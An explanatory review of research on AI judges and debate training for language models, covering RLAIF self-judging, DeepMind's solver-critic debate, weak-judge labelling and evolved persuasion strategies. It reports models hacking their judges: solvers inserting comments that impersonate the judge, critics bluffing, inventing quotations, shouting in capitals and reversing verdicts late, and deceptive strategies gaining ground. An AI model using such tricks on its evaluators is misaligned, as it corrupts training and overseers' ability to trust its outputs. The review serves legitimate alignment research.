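Developers already use models as judges in training, a method called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) shows how this can go wrong. A small model, Qwen3 4B, answered school mathematics problems and judged its own answers. It was then trained to make the answers it accepted more likely. After two rounds, it accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, but the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

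Zhou had kept accuracy low on purpose by stopping the model from writing out its reasoning. Let a be the share of answers that are right, w the share of wrong answers the judge accepts, and m the share of right answers it rejects. Then

acceptance rate − accuracy = (1 − a)w − am

Since w can't exceed 1, the gap can't exceed 1 − a, so a model that is usually right has little room to hack the judge. When the model could reason and started at 84% accuracy, the gap was only about 9 points.

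Requiring judges from three model families to all agree didn't solve the problem, since they still accepted 55% of the wrong answers. Making the judge commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging helped far more, cutting the share of wrong answers it accepted from 72% to about 1%.

### The training game

Debate adds an opponent with a reason to point out what the judge missed. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) found that training models to win debates made judges more accurate on reading comprehension questions, while training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent did not. The debaters had to defend assigned answers, which were wrong half the time, so the study couldn't show whether debate teaches a model to give better answers.

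In August 2026, a team at Google DeepMind tested that directly. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used a game with two roles:

1. The solver reads a mathematics problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution with a final answer.
2. The critic reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short criticism.
3. The judge reads both and decides whether the final answer is right. The researchers run the judge eight times and count the votes.
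4. The solver's reward is r, the share of votes in its favour, and the critic's reward is 1 − r. If six of the eight votes favour the solver, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.
5. Training makes the solutions and criticisms that earn high rewards more likely. One model plays both roles, and the judge never changes.

The solver has a reason to be right, because a correct solution should be harder to attack. The critic, however, can gain by raising false objections. If a correct solution would win seven of the eight votes with the critic's agreement, the critic would earn a reward of 0.125 by agreeing. A false objection that changed two of those votes would raise the reward to 0.375. The critic therefore has an incentive to be honest only if the judge can tell real objections from false ones.

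Kenton and colleagues saw the effect of this incentive. One version of the prompt told the critic to be an "Honest Broker" and to confirm correct solutions. Early in training the critic often did, but by the end it rarely conceded anything and behaved just like a critic told to find the strongest evidence against every solution.

### Accuracy and the judge's reliability

A model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class served as both solver and critic, and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong high-school students. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems by itself. The solver started slightly below that rate but soon passed it.

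The researchers compared debate with two alternatives, training on the judge's verdict alone and training on the true answers. They used the true answers as a reward only in the last of these, and otherwise just to measure results.

| Source of the solver's reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems (%) |
|---|---|
| Judge, after reading only the solution | 72.6 |
| Judge, after reading the solution and a criticism | 74.7 |
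| True answer | 77.3 |

Training on the true answers shows roughly the best result to hope for. It beat the judge alone by 4.7 points, and debate beat the judge alone by 2.1, so

share of the gap recovered = (74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

This share is imprecise because both differences are small. If debate's true peak were at the bottom of its 95% interval (73.7%), the share would be about 23%. If the peak for true answers were at the bottom of its own interval (75.9%), the share would be about 66%. The figure for true answers also comes from a single training run.

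The results after the peak matter more. With the judge alone, accuracy fell as training continued even though the reward kept rising, whereas with debate, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer who has the true answers can stop training at the best moment, but then has little need for a judge. Without those answers, the rising reward looks like progress, and the developer can't tell when the model has started to get worse.

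Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge's reliability with the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong answers the judge accepts, and FN and TN are the numbers of right and wrong answers it rejects. An MCC of 1 means perfect judgement, and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose 75 of 100 answers are right. If the judge accepts 70 of those and 5 of the 25 wrong ones, its MCC is 0.73. If the solver then learns to make wrong answers convincing, the judge might accept all 75 right answers and 20 wrong ones. The solver's acceptance rate rises from 75% to 95%, but the judge's MCC falls to 0.40.

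With the judge alone, MCC fell steadily. The solver learned to insert comments impersonating the judge or the critic, and did so in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training and in nearly all of them by 60%. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, MCC stayed stable for much longer. The solver still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem flawed, but it didn't develop the same tricks.

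Slower training may explain part of this. For debate, the researchers made each adjustment to the model a quarter of the size, and only half of each batch trained the solver. They don't describe a judge-only run trained as slowly. But slower training is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because debate also passed judge-only training's peak. Comparisons between earlier and later versions of the players suggest that both had roughly stopped improving by 40% of the way through training and did not collapse afterwards.

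### The word limit

Debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run. The judge favoured long criticisms, so in preliminary experiments without a limit, the critic learned to write much longer replies and won on almost every problem. Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in a post, also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, that accuracy collapsed in those experiments. Kenton and colleagues think debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restrains the players.

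The 100-word limit applies only to the visible criticism, so the critic can still reason at any length. But it may not have room to explain what it finds. It can point out a wrong sum in one sentence. If a proof relies on a condition that fails in one unusual case, the critic may have to restate the condition, construct the case and show why it changes the answer. A weak judge needs that explanation most, and it may not fit within the limit.

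A separate experiment shows that it can be hard to convince the judge of the truth. Kenton and colleagues trained a critic with the true answers while keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned to classify solutions reasonably well when rewarded for doing so correctly, but it improved only slowly when rewarded for getting the judge to reach the right verdict. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

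### Critics that bluff

The critics behaved worse with a weaker judge. In one set of runs, the researchers turned off the judge's private reasoning and limited its reply to fewer than fifty words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs. It falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, used bold type and capitals for emphasis, and invented quotations from the solution, which comes close to attacking a straw man.

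With the weakened judge, accuracy and the judge's reliability held up best when the solver could rebut the criticism, less well with criticism alone, and worst with no debate. The solver's rebuttals also began to use capital letters and accusations, but the judge focused more on the mathematics. In preliminary tests with the standard judge, the rebuttal made no difference.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't regard a lying critic as a failure in itself. After training, they would use only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate, so the critic can act like a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts. That makes sense if the aim is to test the solver's answers as hard as possible. They are less happy with the empty emphasis and demands for a verdict in the transcripts, which look like judge hacking.

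Training that rewards false objections also creates a risk outside the debate, because the solver and the critic are the same model, which people will later use. The experiment didn't test whether this dishonesty spreads to other tasks.

### When accuracy and judge hacking rise together

Kenton and colleagues contrast their result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the solver became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. The critic used emotive language to condemn correct solutions as incomplete or inadequate, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a longer version that gave the critic a second turn at the end, it learned to call the solution correct at first and then denounce it when the solver could no longer reply. A record of commitments would expose this reversal, but the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, usually accepted it.

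A solver can improve even when the judge is often wrong, because training compares several solutions to the same problem. Suppose a harsh critic leads the judge to accept only 30% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. Right answers still earn more reward on average, so training continues to favour them.

Kenton and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to how hard the problems were. Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B on easier problems, most of which it could already solve, and limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Google DeepMind's problems were hard enough that the model still had to learn both to solve them and to criticize solutions.

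The word limit may matter just as much. A critic with 768 tokens can write several hundred words, and Google DeepMind's critic also came to dominate when it could write at length. The weakness of the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, may also have contributed, since Google DeepMind's weakened judge was easily swayed by bluffs. But when Wells and colleagues used a stronger judge, it also rejected more and more correct solutions, though more gradually, so a weak judge isn't the whole explanation. Neither team reports trying a tight word limit on Wells and colleagues' problems, so it is unclear how much of the difference the limit explains.

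It is also unclear whether the critic needs training. In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by having Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 solutions to each problem and 50 criticisms of each solution, then selecting the ones that did best with the judge. On coding problems, selecting solutions with no critic made them more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic removed this effect, but selecting the most effective criticisms brought almost no further gain.

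In preliminary runs at Google DeepMind, by contrast, a judge with an untrained critic did no better than a judge alone. This may be because Arcadia Alignment chose the best solution to each problem separately, while training can discover one trick that works on every problem. An untrained critic might catch individual convincing errors but miss a trick like that. Arcadia Alignment's main results also come from only 28 problems.

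### Better labels for training

Debate can also help before any training, by helping a judge decide which answers to reward. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested this on 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed an answer, a second copy of it decided whether to agree, and a weaker model judged whether the answer was right. The paper compared this with a form of consultancy in which the strong model chose its own answer and nobody challenged it.

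They measured the judge's verdicts with macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for right and wrong answers. Debate raised this score in three of five pairings of models. The gain was 14.0 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro judged by Gemini 3 Flash, 15.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 judged by Opus 4.5, and 7.3 or 14.0 for the stronger Qwen pair, depending on the judge's prompt. In these pairings, the judges accepted wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. Accepting a wrong answer is the more damaging mistake in training, because it rewards the model for being wrong.

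The other two pairings showed no benefit. Elasky and colleagues suggest that debate helps only when the critic is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks what the critic says, though five pairings are too few to establish this. Without a critic, gpt-oss-20B checked the answer itself in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts, compared with only 16% to 31% when there was a critic. In the rest of its correct verdicts with a critic, it mostly summarized what the debaters had said.

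Even the successful judges may have trusted the critic too much. *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a June 2026 update by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, reports that the stronger Qwen judge had a recall of 0.875 when the critic was right but 0.466 when it was wrong. The problems that mislead critics are probably harder, which explains some of the drop. But the researchers also suspect that the judge often just approved the critic's verdict. A judge that relies on the critic's honesty in this way will fail if the critic has learned to bluff in training.

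The update also added mathematics, where some of debate's apparent advantage came from comparing it with consultancy. In consultancy, a model defends an answer at length, which made judges worse at spotting errors than when they read only the original solution. For the stronger Qwen pair, macro-F1 was 0.690 with debate, 0.535 with consultancy, and 0.641 with the solution alone. Debate's gain was therefore about 15 points over consultancy but about 5 over the solution alone. For gpt-oss, debate scored 0.746 and the solution alone 0.750.

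A commenter objected that the setup was closer to an assisted grader than to adversarial debate, since the critic was free to agree. Elasky and colleagues accepted this description. Their results support asking for an independent second opinion but don't show what happens when the critic gains by attacking.

### Strategies evolved for persuasion

Rewarding persuasion might still have an advantage over rewarding truth. A model trained on known answers can do well by memorizing what works on those questions, while a debater has to give reasons. Reedi, Gaven and colleagues tested this idea in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) by evolving prompts instead of retraining models.

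They began with 35 debating strategies in seven families, such as logic, authority, emotional appeal and deception. One of the deceptive prompts simply said "You invent data". Qwen 2.5 models used the strategies to debate reading questions before a judge that couldn't see the text. In each of 20 generations, the less successful half of each family dropped out, and a model wrote variations on the rest. (One family of deliberately bad strategies evolved the other way, as a control.)

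In the persuasion version, strategies competed for wins and received Elo ratings, as chess players do. The expected chance that strategy i beats strategy j is

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((Rⱼ − Rᵢ) / 400))

where R is a strategy's rating. A lead of 100 points gives an expected chance of about 64%. In the truth version, two strategies worked as a team and gained points when the judge chose the right answer.

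The gap between accuracy on the questions used for evolution and accuracy on new ones was up to 13.94 percentage points smaller for strategies evolved for persuasion than for those evolved for truth. The persuasion strategies also often matched or beat the truth strategies on new questions. However, their gap was often smaller because they were less accurate on the original questions. Many of the tests used only three, five or ten questions, so a single question could change the result a lot. With the 32B model and 100 questions, the truth strategies had a slightly smaller gap.

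In the example Reedi and colleagues show, logical strategies led for most of the run, but deceptive ones overtook them in the last two generations. A short experiment could miss this shift, because honest argument may be the easiest way to improve at first, while deception may work better later. The researchers advise against optimizing for persuasion alone.

### Disputes without a checkable answer

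Debates about mathematics are easier to judge because the judge can redo a sum that a critic claims is wrong. Google DeepMind's judge could solve two-thirds of the problems alone. A judge can't calculate whether a summary is fair or a research plan is promising, and Kenton and colleagues expect that judges will find it much harder to tell persuasive or flattering arguments from sound ones on such questions. Zhou's remedy is also hard to apply to them, because a judge can't check an essay by writing its own and looking for an exact match.

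Tricks that fool a judge may also carry over to new tasks more easily than skill does. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the judge's rewards differed much less between training problems and new ones than rewards based on the true answers did. The researchers suggest that a judge has the same weaknesses on every question, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, a few tasks with an easily fooled judge could teach a model habits it uses on other tasks.

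Even occasional errors by a judge could lead a model to make many more mistakes as it learns. Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, study a model that must learn the judge's standards from its verdicts. They prove that for any constant d above 1, there are problems on which the best learner makes d mistakes with a perfect judge, but at least on the order of d × k mistakes if the judge errs k times. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the number of mistakes can stay close to k in the long run. Ignoring constant factors, with d = 10 and 100 wrong verdicts, the learner would make roughly 1,000 mistakes in the debate setting, compared with close to 100 in ordinary learning. These are worst cases, so they don't predict how often a real model would fail.

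Lechner and colleagues also construct problems that two debaters can learn by cooperating but not by competing. So competition is not always the best way to learn from a judge, even in theory.

More elaborate rules haven't yet solved the problem in practice. In prover-estimator debate, a later design meant to handle obfuscated arguments, one player breaks a claim into parts and the other estimates how likely each part is to be true. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained models to play it on reading questions and found that the models exploited weaknesses in the estimates or settled into uninformative play. They blame a mismatch between the theory's incentives and what models can learn in training. But they used only Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, so the failure is weak evidence about larger ones.

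Brown-Cohen and Kenton plan to extend debate to tasks without clear answers, possibly using a stronger model as a stand-in for the truth. Scores would then measure agreement with the stronger model, which could share the judge's weaknesses. Even on such tasks, a program can check for some misconduct, such as invented quotations. It can search the solver's text for any words the critic puts in quotation marks and penalize the critic if they aren't there. This wouldn't catch a misleading paraphrase, but it would remove the reward for inventing quotations without limiting how much an honest critic can explain.
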